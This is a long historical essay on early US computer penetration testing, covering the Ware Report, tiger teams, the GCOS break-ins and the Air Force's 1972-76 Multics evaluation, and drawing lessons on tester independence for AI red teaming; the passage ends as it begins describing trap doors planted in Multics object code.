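# What early computer penetration testing teaches about independence in AI red teaming

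## Penetration testing, AI red teaming and what independence means

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break a system's security in order to find its flaws. The practice developed in the United States in the late 1960s, when government agencies asked small groups of specialists to test whether the computers they were buying could protect secret information. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use a descendant of this method called red teaming, which means deliberate adversarial testing. AI red teamers look for ways someone can make a model cause harm and for cases where it causes harm unprompted. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

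In both early penetration testing and AI red teaming, the people who built or ran a system have often had a say in who tested it, what the testers could access and what happened to the results. The question of independence is whether such arrangements leave testers free to find flaws and get them fixed. This question arose almost as soon as penetration testing began.

### Why shared computers became a security problem

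Early computers mostly ran jobs in batches. People handed in programs on punched cards, which the machine ran one after another, and came back later for the printouts. Steven Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that an agency with secret work could lock the whole machine in a vault.

Time-sharing ended that simplicity by letting many people use one computer at the same time from separate terminals. The machine switched among them so quickly that each seemed to have it alone. By 1963, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could serve 24 users at once. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) explains that different users' programs and data were now in main memory together, while the users worked out of sight of one another and of the operators. Universities worried mainly that one program might overwrite another, and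 much less that one user might read another's data.

In *Computer Security* (1979), Roger Schell, an Air Force officer, distinguished two ways of running a computer that holds classified data. In dedicated mode, every user is cleared for everything on the computer. Guards and fences keep everyone else out, so no failure inside the computer can give a secret to someone without the right to it. In multilevel mode, the computer holds data of several classifications and must prevent each user from seeing data above their clearance. Security then depends on the software, and Schell warned that a software failure would almost certainly go unnoticed.

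The reasons for wanting the riskier mode were practical. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified cargo and passengers, but sometimes had to make a mission secret while using the same aircraft and crews. According to Lipner, by 1970 it wanted to handle those missions on its new mainframes while people without clearance kept using them. Willis Ware (2008), in *RAND and the Information Evolution*, recalled that a defence contractor in St. Louis had an expensive computer to pay for, and asked permission to run classified work related to a fighter aircraft alongside jobs sent in by local businesses. The Defense Department found it had no policy for this. An Air Force panel later estimated that doing without multilevel machines cost $100 million a year.

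### The 1967 papers and the Ware Report

The problem came into public view in April 1967, at a computer conference in Atlantic City. Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had arranged a session on it. RAND was a non-profit research organisation with close ties to the Air Force. Ware's own paper, *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), described how information could leak from a typical shared machine through wiretaps, stray radio emissions, failed circuits, a bribed operator, a maintenance engineer who learns how the protections work, or a clever user.

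Ware then asked who could vouch for such a machine. A computer has so many internal states that some will never occur in its lifetime, and a large program has paths that may run only once, so an error can stay hidden indefinitely. Somebody still had to certify the software. The military had security officers to take responsibility, but a business had nobody comparable. Ware wondered whether a business must take the manufacturer's word, and how it would know that the manufacturer had not left a secret way in. Engineers call this a trap door, which is code planted on purpose to bypass security checks when triggered.

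The other speaker from the defence world was Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. His open affiliation was unusual, since the agency rarely advertised its existence. Peters argued that designers must treat every user's program as hostile. Commercial machines of the day often stopped one program from writing to another's memory but not from reading it, which did not protect secrets. Peters also wanted an appropriate authority to approve the operating system, the master program that shares the machine among its users, and wanted its critical code kept small enough to check thoroughly. MacKenzie and Pottinger see this last point as an early sign of the security kernel, a small core that controls all access to data and is simple enough to verify.

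In October 1967 the Defense Department set up a task force on computer security, chaired by Ware, with members from the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency, defence contractors, computer firms and universities. It worked until 1969 and delivered its findings in February 1970 as the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, soon known as the Ware Report.

The task force's central finding was that existing technology could not provide a secure system in an open environment, where people without clearance worked at unprotected terminals over unprotected lines. It thought a shared computer could be acceptably safe if all its users had clearance and all its terminals and lines were protected. It also thought one machine could alternate between secret and open work if operators cleaned it out in between. It advised against serving users with and without clearance at the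 same time.

Operating systems were too large for anyone to test under every condition. The task force thought the most serious risk was probably loopholes that the designers had not foreseen. Its members had no test results to support this, so they relied on the experience of people who had built shared systems and had watched users combine harmless-looking actions with disastrous results.

From that experience, the task force concluded that technically competent people should deliberately try to penetrate a system before anyone trusted it, and that some attempts should be unannounced if the data were sensitive enough. The testers should belong to neither the design group nor the agency operating the machine, and should be, in the Defense Science Board's words, "not administratively responsible to either". This demanding standard excludes the builder's own staff and any contractor who answers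 to the builder.

Few people outside the defence world could read the Defense Science Board report when it first came out. The task force wrote that its findings should circulate to industry and research groups, and conceded that they contained little or nothing traceable to classified sources. The report was still marked Confidential, because readers would take it for official policy. The public reissue is dated October 1979, more than nine years after the original.

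### From tiger teams to red teams

The attempts at penetration went ahead anyway. In the 1970s, a group officially assigned to carry out penetration tests was called a tiger team, and the term had appeared in official documents by 1972. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the consultant James Anderson (1972) reported the conclusions of an expert panel that Schell had commissioned for the Air Force. He noted that no known tiger team had yet failed.

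Schell, who served on several such teams, wrote that a team worked as a legitimate user with access to only a small part of the information in the system. It then tried to get past the internal controls and show that it could reach the rest. In every case he took part in, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. He had reason to pick striking cases, because he was arguing for a research programme that the Air Force had just cut, but Anderson's panel had reported the same result, also without exception, seven years earlier.

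The name *tiger team* also covered tests of physical security. Its entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes professionals who left cardboard signs reading "bomb" inside defence installations, and adds that a spectacular success could send a base commander into early retirement. This is more folklore than history, but it does illustrate how a good test can damage the career of the person who let the testers in.

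"Red team" comes from military exercises, where red was the colour of the side playing the enemy. Computer security adopted the phrase, and for many purposes it replaced the older term. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, ran a red team for outside clients. According to Sandia's *Keep telling yourself*, the team chose its targets by asking a client's executives about their "worst nightmares", then attacked, and afterwards went over the data with the client.

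Developers of large language models borrowed the name and the practice in the early 2020s. Their testers play the adversary as tiger teams did, but they mostly write prompts, and they usually look for faulty behaviour the model learned in training rather than mistakes in code. Success is also harder to recognise. A tiger team knew it had succeeded when it read a file above its clearance, but an AI red team needs somebody to decide beforehand what counts as harm, and that person's decision determines much of the result.

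### Three problems that kept returning

Builders have an insider blind spot, missing some of their own errors because they share the assumptions that produced them. Anderson's general explanation was that commercial designers had only ever imagined a harmless environment, in which any breach would be an accident, so they built controls to contain accidents. Schell gave a small example in which an IBM computer holding sensitive Air Force procurement data protected its users with secret passwords. When the tiger team requested the password file by name, the computer printed it and left no trace of the request. Its designers had considered passwords and printing separately, but not together.

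Scope, which covers what testers may examine, by what means and for how long, causes a different problem. A team that works only as an ordinary user at a terminal will not discover that someone could tap the line or bribe the operator, though Ware had listed both dangers in 1967. Sandia limited its red team to publicly available attacks, announced in advance, and the team still broke in, which made the demonstration more convincing. But if the team had failed under those rules, the client would have learned very little about an attacker who ignored them.

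A test's sponsor can also control who learns of its findings. At about the time of the Ware task force, RAND tested a computer installation with the installation's full knowledge and got in. By Ware's account, the team offered its sponsor, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, the choice of putting a message on every terminal, crashing the system, or informing the installation. The agency chose the last. That was sensible, but the decision was the sponsor's, and no one else who used similar machines was entitled to hear the result.

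Governments may have a further motive for silence, because an agency that both tests its own systems and attacks others' can exploit the flaws it finds. Hunt (2012), in *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar*, traces how American analysts gained expertise by testing their own time-sharing systems, and how intelligence agencies later used that expertise to attack others.

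Disclosing flaws to the builder is not enough either. The builder may fix only the reported flaw and leave the design that produced it, a habit that critics came to call "penetrate and patch." Anderson wrote that fixing what a tiger team finds gives no assurance that the team found everything, and that if a team finds nothing, the system's security is unknown. He added that results depended heavily on who was on the team, so the choice of testers matters when judging the results.

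### Five questions of independence

The word "independent" is too vague for comparing a 1972 Air Force team with a company that tests AI models today. Five narrower questions make the comparison clearer.

1. Who employs and pays the testers? The Ware task force wanted people answerable neither to the designers nor to the operators. A tester who hopes for the next contract from the builder falls short of that, however honest the work.
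2. Who sets the scope? If the builder chooses the targets, the test inherits the builder's idea of where danger lies, and with it the blind spot.
3. What access do the testers get? Schell's team began with an ordinary user's privileges. Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974), in *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, had something else in mind when they described penetration testing as reading through a system's source materials by hand for weaknesses, a technique they considered "quite primitive". The two methods need different permissions and are likely to turn up different flaws.
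4. Who controls publication? It may be the tester, the builder, the sponsor or a government classifier, and each has different reasons to keep quiet.
5. Who judges the repair? Somebody must decide whether a fix works and whether it has opened a new hole.

The answers need not agree with one another. The Ware Report was strict about who could certify a new system, but it left the choice of retests after a malfunction or modification largely to a security officer appointed by the agency running the machine. Financial independence can also limit access, because builders show their source code and design documents most readily to people they employ or trust. A team with no ties to the builder may therefore have to work from outside with very little information, while an in-house team sees everything but shares the habits of the people whose work it is checking.

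### An invented example: counting the flaws nobody found

A made-up example shows how shared habits can weaken testing. Two teams test the same system separately. Team A finds 20 flaws and Team B finds 15, with 5 flaws on both lists, so together they have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws. The remaining question is how many flaws both teams missed.

Biologists face the same problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch; the share of marked fish in the second batch indicates how large the population is. The method is called capture-recapture, and software engineers have adapted it to estimate how many defects remain after several reviewers have inspected a program or a design. Here, Team B found 5 of Team A's 20 flaws, or a quarter. If Team B finds about a quarter of whatever is there, its own 15 flaws are a quarter of the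 total:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Thirty flaws are known, so about 30 remain.

Now suppose that both teams trained in the same office and look in the same places. They still find 20 and 15 flaws, but the overlap rises to 12, so the estimate falls to (20 × 15) / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 different flaws between them, so only 2 seem to be left. But the system hasn't changed, and if it really contains 60 flaws, 37 are still undiscovered.

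The second estimate also looks more trustworthy than the first. With the usual correction for small samples, the overlap of 5 gives a total of about 55 with a standard error of 14, which reflects how little is known. The overlap of 12 gives about 25 with a standard error of 2. A manager comparing the two would be badly misled into preferring the second because it looks more precise.

The formula depends on four assumptions. The set of flaws must stay the same between the two tests, so nobody may repair any in the meantime. The teams must be able to tell when they have found the same flaw. One team finding a flaw must not change the other's chance of finding it, and the flaws should be about equally easy to find. In practice, some flaws are more obvious than others, and both teams find those, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low even when the teams have never met. If the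 teams divide the system between them, they overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high.

Two teams with separate employers are more likely to be independent in this statistical sense than two teams who both work for the builder. Separate employers don't guarantee independence, though, because two firms can hire people with the same training and tools. The estimate also covers only the parts of the system that the teams are allowed to examine. If neither team may examine the operator's console, no flaw there can appear on either list.

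## Air Force tests of GCOS and the failure of patching

In the early 1970s, testers working for the US government repeatedly broke into GCOS, a commercial operating system that General Electric had written for its large GE-600 computers. Honeywell took over GCOS when it bought General Electric's computer business in 1970. An intelligence organisation tried to fix the flaws itself, and a military buyer made security a contract requirement, but neither approach kept the testers out. Roger Schell took part in several of these tests and later used them to argue that finding and patching flaws could not make a computer secure.

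### The Pentagon machine

The Air Force Data Services Center ran a General Electric GE-635 for two groups in the Pentagon. The Office of the Secretary of Defense used top secret data, the Air Staff used data no higher than secret, and the two shared some files. In Yost's (2012) *An Interview with Roger R. Schell*, Schell recalled that the centre wanted people with top secret clearance to be able to fetch secret files directly from the shared machine, while people with secret clearance could not reach anything above their level. In 1979, Schell also described a proposal to connect unsecured terminals for unclassified work. Either change would have made the machine a multilevel system.

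The centre had some grounds for optimism, since the manufacturer advertised the system's security and General Electric sold time on the same kind of computer to the public. Schell thought the commercial service had persuaded some people in the Pentagon that the machine ought to be good enough for them too.

The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, which bought electronic equipment, hired Anderson to check. Anderson, who prepared the 1972 planning study for the division, had served on the Ware task force and had worked on computer security for the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). He did most of the testing alone. Schell, who had just finished a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took over the contract, went along to learn, and had to approve Anderson's reports.

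One flaw they found was in the password check. When someone logged in, GCOS copied part of its stored password list into main memory to compare with the password they typed. It then left the copy where a user could easily print it without a trace. Anyone who printed it could log in as somebody else.

*Computer Operating System Vulnerabilities*, a March 1979 article in the NSA's in-house journal, describes this kind of mistake as one of seven common classes of flaw. In such cases, the system leaves confidential data in memory or storage that other users can reach. Specialists called searching through this leftover data "scavenging".

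This hole looks easy to close, since the system could erase the copy of the password list after each check. But the testers found other holes, and Schell attributed the password flaw to designers' common failure to consider deliberate misuse. Erasing the copy would not fix any other flaws that failure had caused.

The Pentagon gave up the plan. It put secret and top secret work on separate computers and carried tapes between them in one direction only.

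### Repairs by an intelligence organisation

Some advocates of multilevel computing blamed the manufacturer. They said government designers were more aware of security and would avoid such flaws. Schell describes an unnamed organisation that handled sensitive intelligence. It had put substantial effort into fixing much the same version of GCOS and was confident of the result.

A tiger team led mainly by Anderson easily bypassed the fixes. Any user could reach any information in the machine, as well as classified information in other computers on the same network. The organisation had believed, and told others, that nobody could reach some of those computers. The team disproved this without having set out to test it, which, Schell told Yost, "didn't endear us, particularly". If the organisation had confined the test to its own machine, it would have gone on believing that those computers were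 out of reach.

The team also left a trap door. Programs running under GCOS requested operating system services through a hardware instruction called Master Mode Entry, or MME, which passed control to the privileged part of the system. The testers added their own service, which gave access to everything to anyone who requested it in the right way. Anderson called it the "Roger Schell Memorial MME". The team described the trap door in its report to show the organisation what an intruder could leave behind.

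The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had a similar experience with an on-line system called DIAOLS, according to Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*. In 1969 the agency was running an earlier version that encrypted its data and checked each user's right to see it. After someone proposed using the system for multilevel work, the agency developed an expanded version on top of GCOS and tested it extensively in-house.

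From July 1971 to August 1972, teams drawn from the intelligence community ran their own tests. They penetrated GCOS so thoroughly that they controlled it from a distant terminal. Van Vleck quotes an NSA history: "For the DIA, the test was a disaster." Further tests were proposed, but DIAOLS never received certification for multilevel use.

The in-house tests may have looked for something other than ways to break in. CIA's *Community On-Line Intelligence System (COINS) Experiment* describes how the intelligence agencies planned to judge another shared network. The technical and security side would pass if at least 75 percent of one agency's queries to the others were answered correctly in a reasonable time "without accidental spillage", and if the agencies could account for every message. A network full of cooperative users could meet that standard and still be easy to break into. If the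 DIA tested DIAOLS by a similar standard, even extensive in-house testing would have given it little warning of such weaknesses.

DIAOLS may be the system that Schell declined to name. Both accounts involve an intelligence body, GCOS and a team that took complete control, and the dates are compatible. If they describe the same test, this series includes three known GCOS tests, not four, and the DIAOLS result does not independently confirm Schell's.

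### A security requirement in a contract

The biggest military customer for GCOS was the World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS), a network of computers for American commanders. Van Vleck dates the sale to October 1971 and puts it at $46 million for 35 mainframes with a special version of GCOS. The sale led to a significant expansion of the Phoenix factory that built the mainframes. Outside teams had begun testing DIAOLS three months before the order and finished ten months after it, so the military committed to GCOS before one of the main tests of it was complete.

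Schell's 1979 article calls the customer only "a major command and control system", but his interview with Yost makes clear which system he meant. Advocates assured the future users that the machines would become multilevel secure because the contract required it. The requirement gave less assurance than they suggested, because the Ware task force had concluded the year before that nobody had the technology for the most demanding form of multilevel security.

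An extensive tiger team evaluation for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which Schell dated to around the mid-1970s, found many deep and complex flaws. The testers judged that practical repair was impossible and that the computer was "not only insecure but insecurable". This is a much stronger claim than the one about the Pentagon machine, whose published flaw had an obvious fix. It is also harder to check, because Schell does not list the flaws or explain what repairing them would have involved.

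The programme's managers lowered their expectations, and Van Vleck lists the machines as "not multi-level". Schell wrote that one major computer system, which he did not name, lacked the multilevel security its backers had promised, so Air Force sites had to obtain clearances for many more users and spend millions of dollars on extra equipment. He also cited a military official's remark that the 35 large computers in one network would never truly serve the purpose they were bought for. The WWMCCS order was also for 35 computers.

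### Who told the story

Most public information about these tests comes from the people who carried them out. Schell was a member of the teams, approved at least some of their reports, and had his own research programme to defend. His involvement calls for more caution about the judgement "insecurable" and about how typical his examples were. It doesn't cast doubt on the break-ins themselves, because a team can show the owner a printed password list, and the owners acted on the results even though doing so was a considerable burden.

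The testers did fairly well on two of the five questions of independence. They worked for the government rather than General Electric, and at the intelligence organisation they also judged the repairs instead of leaving that to the people who had made them. They did less well on publication. Results went to the sponsors, and Schell's article, which appeared years later, still did not name the intelligence organisation or the command network. Another buyer considering GCOS in 1972 could not have looked any of this up.

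A public reply from General Electric or Honeywell about GCOS is hard to find. Earl Boebert, who managed the Honeywell office that promoted Multics to the government, told Van Vleck that his office hoped to move WWMCCS from GCOS to Multics. He also said that the Phoenix division hated the office's later effort to get a government security rating for Multics, because it saw the effort as a threat to its planned successor to GCOS. So some people at Honeywell stood to gain from a poor opinion of GCOS, and others had good reason to say nothing.

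Companies that sold computer time also had a tradition of handling security problems "quietly and privately", according to The New York Times' *Case of the Purloined Password*. When one of them, NCSS, finally warned all its remote customers to change their passwords, it was the first such alert by a major firm in the industry's 25-year history. The warning did not mention that anyone had stolen passwords.

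There is a little more from the agencies' side, nearly all of it from the NSA. The history that Van Vleck quotes on DIAOLS is probably a 1998 draft by an unknown author. flyingpenguin's *NSA top secret history of computer security* covers the draft's release under a freedom of information request. If so, the quoted history is the NSA's account of another agency's embarrassment, written about 25 years later.

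*Computer Operating System Vulnerabilities* is closer to the events and agrees with nearly everything the testers claimed. It states that a knowledgeable user can penetrate any computer system, and that nobody could certify any large operating system then in use as completely secure. This agreement is not wholly independent either, because two NSA researchers had served on the panel behind Anderson's 1972 study.

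### Schell's case against penetrate and patch

In 1979 Schell set out a general argument implicit in these tests. He wrote that there are two ways to evaluate a computer's internal controls. If designers build the controls on a sound and carefully formulated basis, an evaluator can analyse whether they work. Otherwise the evaluator can only search for ways in, patch whatever turns up, and argue that the system is secure because there is no other known way in.

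The search required by the second method can never be complete. Schell wrote that trying every possible program on a substantial computer would take until after the sun had burned out. A rough calculation supports his claim. The GE-635 used 36-bit words, so a routine that takes two words as input has 2^72 possible inputs, or about 4.7 × 10^21. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 150 million years. Adding a third word raises that to about 10^19 years, far longer than the 5 × 10^9 or so years the sun has left.

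This is why Anderson warned that a failed test leaves a system's security unknown. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, whose class Schell had taken at MIT, made the same point about software in general when he said that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

The defender is also at a disadvantage because an attacker needs only one hole that the testers missed. Suppose, generously, that testers have a 95 percent chance of finding each of a system's 100 holes, independently of the rest. On average they would still miss five, and their chance of finding all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

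Schell gave two reasons, both drawn from experience, to doubt that repeated rounds of testing would reduce the number of holes. First, new testers tend to find new holes, even after earlier teams have found all they could, and a real attacker is likely to involve new people. Second, the fixes are likely to contain mistakes. He argued that most holes come from human oversight in a difficult design problem, and whoever writes the patch faces the same problem. The intelligence organisation's failed repairs support this second point, as does a later test of Multics, in which the team got in through a hole that Honeywell had opened while correcting earlier ones.

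These replies would be more convincing with numbers. Schell does not report how many flaws each team found or how long each took, so readers cannot tell whether later teams were finding fewer flaws or more obscure ones. A system in which the tenth team needs a year to find a flaw is harder to attack than one in which it needs an afternoon, even though both still have flaws.

He said that most computer professionals knew no way to penetrate the systems they used, because they wanted to get a job done. But even junior and inexperienced people consistently succeeded when given the assignment. Possible attackers also outnumbered authorised users, because telephone lines, links to other computers and carelessly supervised job submission let in people the operators had never heard of.

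An attacker can also rehearse on a different machine. Commercial computers of the same model run much the same software, so someone can develop an attack on a computer they own or may legitimately use, make their mistakes there, and approach the real target only when the method works. With GCOS, for example, an attacker could have paid for practice time on General Electric's commercial service, which ran on the same kind of computer as the Pentagon's.

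Schell's last point was about flaws planted on purpose. Tiger teams mostly look for accidental flaws, which anybody might stumble on. A planted trap door can have a trigger as odd as the contents of an unclassified telegram, and ordinary testing has almost no chance of supplying the right one. Reading the code is not dependable either. Schell had learned from the theory of computation at MIT that no general procedure can take any program and produce a full specification of what it does. People can still analyse particular programs, especially small ones, but operating systems of that period were large.

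According to a story from the late 1960s, the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas wanted to run secret and unclassified work on one computer. It may be the St. Louis contractor whose request Ware remembered. The project team repeatedly fixed the "last bug", only for another flaw to turn up. In the final round, the testers got in, installed a trap door, and told the sponsors that the exercise was fruitless because no amount of penetration testing would discover a trap door like that.

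Schell told Yost this story as a "legend" and said he had not been there. The story may well have a sound basis, since Anderson had worked on the project. But it is neat enough to read like a story that has been retold many times, so it is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as evidence for it.

Schell concluded that the Air Force was lucky its computers were so easy to break into. He thought the danger would be greater when tiger teams began to fail, because someone could then plausibly claim that a computer was secure.

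His alternative was the security kernel. Its designers would write the access rules as a mathematical model and prove that a kernel following the model allowed no leaks, whatever programs ran on the machine. The proof would cover even attacks the designers had never imagined, which no list of tests can do.

By 1974 a laboratory kernel of about 1,000 instructions was running on a minicomputer. Schell mentioned in passing that a tiger team had tried and failed to break it. By his own reasoning this was very weak evidence of security, so he based his argument on the proofs. The proofs covered only the model, however. To show that the code matched it, the developers relied more on careful engineering and extensive testing than on formal mathematics. Testing was still necessary, but testers now had a much smaller program to examine and an exact statement of what it was supposed to do.

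### What the tests were still good for

Schell's argument shows that we can't conclude a system is secure because nobody has broken into it lately. It doesn't imply that testing is pointless, and Schell plainly didn't think so, since he kept doing it.

Known holes are still worth closing, even if patching cannot prove a system secure. *Computer Operating System Vulnerabilities* accepts much of Schell's case, including that security is best built in from the start and that later patches may create more flaws than they fix. But it recommends correcting errors as they are found, because otherwise the leak continues.

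How much testing achieves also depends on what is being tested. In 1984 a government team spent six months on Multics, which had a far sounder design than GCOS. According to the official report that Van Vleck summarises, the team listed 106 suspected flaws, investigated 84 and confirmed 70. A quarter of those, 17 or 18, were exploitable. Olin Sibert, a consultant on the team, recalled that five would have let an attacker take over the system. None of the 70 was a design error, and Honeywell corrected all but the trivial ones. Sibert estimated that the work took one to two person-years, whereas Schell's teams had usually found serious weaknesses within days.

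So testing and repair can help a soundly designed system a good deal. But the same episode also supports Schell. Air Force testers had examined Multics a decade earlier, and Sibert was highly confident that the new team would find nothing serious, yet he wrote a working attack on the first evening. He also did not recall the team deliberately retesting after Honeywell's fixes. Most of the fixes looked too simple to need it, but Schell had warned that fixes can themselves be flawed.

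Penetration tests also changed people's minds. The Pentagon kept hoping for a multilevel machine after the Ware Report and gave up only after Anderson's break-in. Schell told Yost that the tests became important for people who doubted that a weakness would matter in practice, because a test could show them that any user with any access could read everything in the machine.

But each test persuaded only the owner of the machine tested. Other people found reasons why their own case was different, such as more careful government designers or a stricter contract. By 1979, Schell complained, officials were asking for examples of enemy agents caught in the act, which no friendly test could provide. He compared them with the Germans and Japanese in the Second World War, who trusted the Enigma cipher machine and the Japanese codes respectively, and did not accept that the Allies were reading their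 messages until they had lost.

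## The Air Force evaluation of Multics, 1972 to 1976

Anderson's break-in had persuaded the Pentagon not to put secret and top secret work on the same GCOS machine, but the Pentagon still wanted a computer that could hold both. In February 1972, an Air Force study identified Multics as a candidate. MIT had been developing this time-sharing system since 1965, and Honeywell now sold it. The designers imagined a public utility for computing whose customers might have conflicting interests, so they made security a goal from the start. Schell thought Multics had the best security design of any system his teams tested.

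The evaluation that followed is the best documented of the early penetration tests. The testers published a detailed report, MIT kept a list of the flaws it knew about, and people on both sides later wrote down what they remembered.

### A test meant to change Honeywell's mind

The Air Force first proposed a research project to strengthen Multics. Karger and Schell recalled in their 2002 retrospective, *Thirty Years Later*, that Honeywell declined because it considered Multics "already sufficiently secure".

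The Air Force wanted Multics to attach a classification to every file and running program, and to enforce the rules about who could read what. Schell told Yost that Honeywell's engineers expected these checks to make every job take four times as long. The company also said nobody wanted the checks, although General Motors and Ford had asked for something similar to protect their engineering data. Meanwhile, Honeywell had bought a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* presenting Multics as safe enough for a company's most sensitive information.

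So the Air Force set out to break into Multics, and Karger and Schell openly said that the purpose was to produce evidence that the system needed major improvements. A successful attack would benefit the Air Force and hurt Honeywell. As with GCOS, that interest is no reason to doubt the break-ins. But the team was looking for a persuasive example, so it had little reason to measure how common such examples were, and it did not try to.

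### Customers with the source code

Schell, by then a major, ran the project at the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division. Paul Karger, a second lieutenant, did much of the work, with help from a few other officers and from MITRE, a non-profit engineering organisation that advised the Air Force. Schell had worked on Multics at MIT as a doctoral student and Karger as an undergraduate. Both had left months before anyone considered the test.

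*Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes work done from March 1972 to June 1973, which took less than half of one person's time. Karger and Schell aimed to find one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the procedures for running the system. They also tried to act as a foreign agent would, taking or changing sensitive data without the staff noticing.

The main target was MIT's own Multics machine, which programmers used to develop the system. The Air Force bought time on it, as other outside customers did, under a contract whose stated purpose was security testing. The testers had no privileged account, but any user at MIT could read the Multics source code, so the testers had far more information than an ordinary GCOS customer.

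The testers perfected each attack on the Multics system at the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State, before trying it on the one at MIT. They used privileged accounts at Rome to show that an intruder who controlled a similar machine could prepare in private.

The evaluators' ground rule was to cause no real harm. They kept decrypted passwords and listings of their attack programs in a safe approved for top secret papers, and kept the programs encrypted except when running them. But in June 1972 an attempt based on an out-of-date listing crashed MIT's machine. The maintenance staff, who did not know about the test, blamed a disk error. In October the evaluators had to retype an attack program by hand because the two sites lacked a good data link, and typing errors crashed the machine twice in one day.

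According to Schell, Honeywell knew that the Air Force was trying to break in. The staff were unaware, which made the exercise close to the unannounced tests that the Ware task force had recommended. The testers also set their own scope. They left out physical security because everyone already admitted that the machine room and telephone lines were unprotected. They also did not examine input and output, process management or the administrative programs.

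### Breaking the rules of the design

Multics divided privileges among eight rings, numbered 0 to 7. The supervisor, the core of the operating system, ran in ring 0, the most privileged. Ordinary programs ran in ring 4 and had to call the supervisor for anything beyond their own privileges.

A program calling the supervisor passes it pointers, which are the addresses where it should read data or write results. The supervisor has to check that the caller may use those addresses. Otherwise a user could pass it the address of a protected file and have it write there. On the Honeywell 645, the machine MIT was using, the supervisor followed each pointer once to check it and again to carry out the request. The testers built a pointer that advanced one step each time the machine followed it, so that it led to the user's own data during the check and then to a place that only ring 0 could change.

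In 1979 Schell described a flaw of this kind, in which the user could change a request after its validity had been checked, and blamed a short cut taken for efficiency. The 1974 report instead attributes the flaw to a hasty implementation that overlooked one class of pointers. In that report, the short cut taken for speed concerns a different flaw, which involves master mode, a processor state in which the 645 did not check access.

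The designers required master mode programs to run only in ring 0. They made an exception for a routine that reported errors to users' programs, because switching rings for every error was slow. When someone called this routine incorrectly, it jumped to an address held in a register, a small store inside the processor. Users could set that register, so they could make the machine jump to an instruction of their choice with access checks turned off. Someone had proposed a special audit of such routines, but nobody carried it out.

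The flaw that the testers called the unlocked stack base had a similar history. The designers had at first locked a register so that supervisor code could rely on its contents, but they later unlocked it to help people writing programming languages. They began searching ring 0 for code that still depended on the lock but never finished. Karger and Schell guessed correctly that an incomplete search of so much code had missed something.

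Finding the hardware flaw took more patience. The testers wrote a program called the subverter, which once a minute tried one of 22 forbidden or risky operations. It ran for 1,100 hours over a year without detecting any failed component. But while experimenting with it, they noticed a sequence of instructions that made the 645 skip its access checks. Honeywell told them informally that the error came from a modification engineers had made at MIT and then copied to every other site.

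Karger and Schell estimated the working hours for each task. They had kept no records of the hours, but believed their estimates were, if anything, too high.

| Task | Finding the weakness | Confirming it | Building a convenient attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that skipped access checks | 60 | 5 | 8 | 73 |
| Pointer that moved after the check | 1 | 5 | 24 | 30 |
| Jump in master mode | 0.5 | 2 | none | 2.5 |
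| Unlocked stack base | 0.5 | 8 | 80 | 88.5 |
| Forged user identity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Trap door | 5 | 8 | 5 | 18 |
| Copy of the password file | 1 | 5 | 24 | 30 |
| All tasks | 73 | 38 | 146 | 257 |

The computer time cost $1,560. Finding the weaknesses other than the hardware flaw took only 13 hours. Most of the effort went into making the attacks convenient to use. The totals exclude the time spent writing the subverter and breaking the password cipher.

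Once inside, the testers could change the name by which Multics identified them and gain the privileges of any user, including the system administrator. They could also remove the evidence of their visits. Multics recorded when each file was last used or modified, at such a low level that bypassing the record was almost impossible, so the testers restored the old dates afterwards. They did this with a routine meant for restoring files from backup tapes, which another bug allowed ordinary users to call.

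### The password demonstration

Karger and Schell considered the password file "of minimal value" to an intruder, because it was the best protected file on the machine and anyone who could read it could probably read all the others. They copied it only for completeness, but it was the finding that prompted Honeywell to act.

Multics scrambled its stored passwords with code written by Tom Van Vleck, a Multics designer who also administered MIT's system. Van Vleck explained in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that the code squared each password, treated as a number, and threw away some of the digits. Recovering the missing digits should have required testing only 32 values. A compiler bug made the code square large numbers incorrectly, so the testers had to build special tables, but they still needed only a few hundred attempts per password. The Air Force later supplied a better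 scrambler, so the testers provided part of the repair.

Schell told Yost that a Honeywell vice president had agreed to share the cost of improvements if the Air Force could prove a break-in. Honeywell's managers came to Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, where Karger connected to the MIT machine and printed a visitor's password. The system administrator objected that the testers might have found it on a discarded printout. Schell asked the administrator to change his own password and give the vice president a written copy, and Karger then printed the new password.

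Van Vleck remembers receiving his password on a slip of paper in a Honeywell conference room, so there may have been two such meetings, or the two men may remember the location of one meeting differently. Critics accused Schell of staging a drama instead of doing science. He conceded that there was some drama, and in 2002 he and Karger thanked Van Vleck for his understanding about it.

Honeywell then agreed to pay half the cost of the classification checks, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency paid the rest. The checks did not cause the fourfold slowdown that the engineers who knew Multics best had predicted. In 1979 Schell put the loss of speed at under 1 percent, and he later recalled that the new version had run slightly faster than the old one because the engineers had also tidied up other code. Honeywell included the checks in the standard product, which later earned a government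 security rating of B2.

### Two trap doors

An intruder who relies on an accidental flaw loses access when someone repairs it. To show how an intruder could avoid this, the testers planted trap doors. They altered only the object code, the translated form of a program that the machine runs, so that anyone reading the source code would see nothing wrong.

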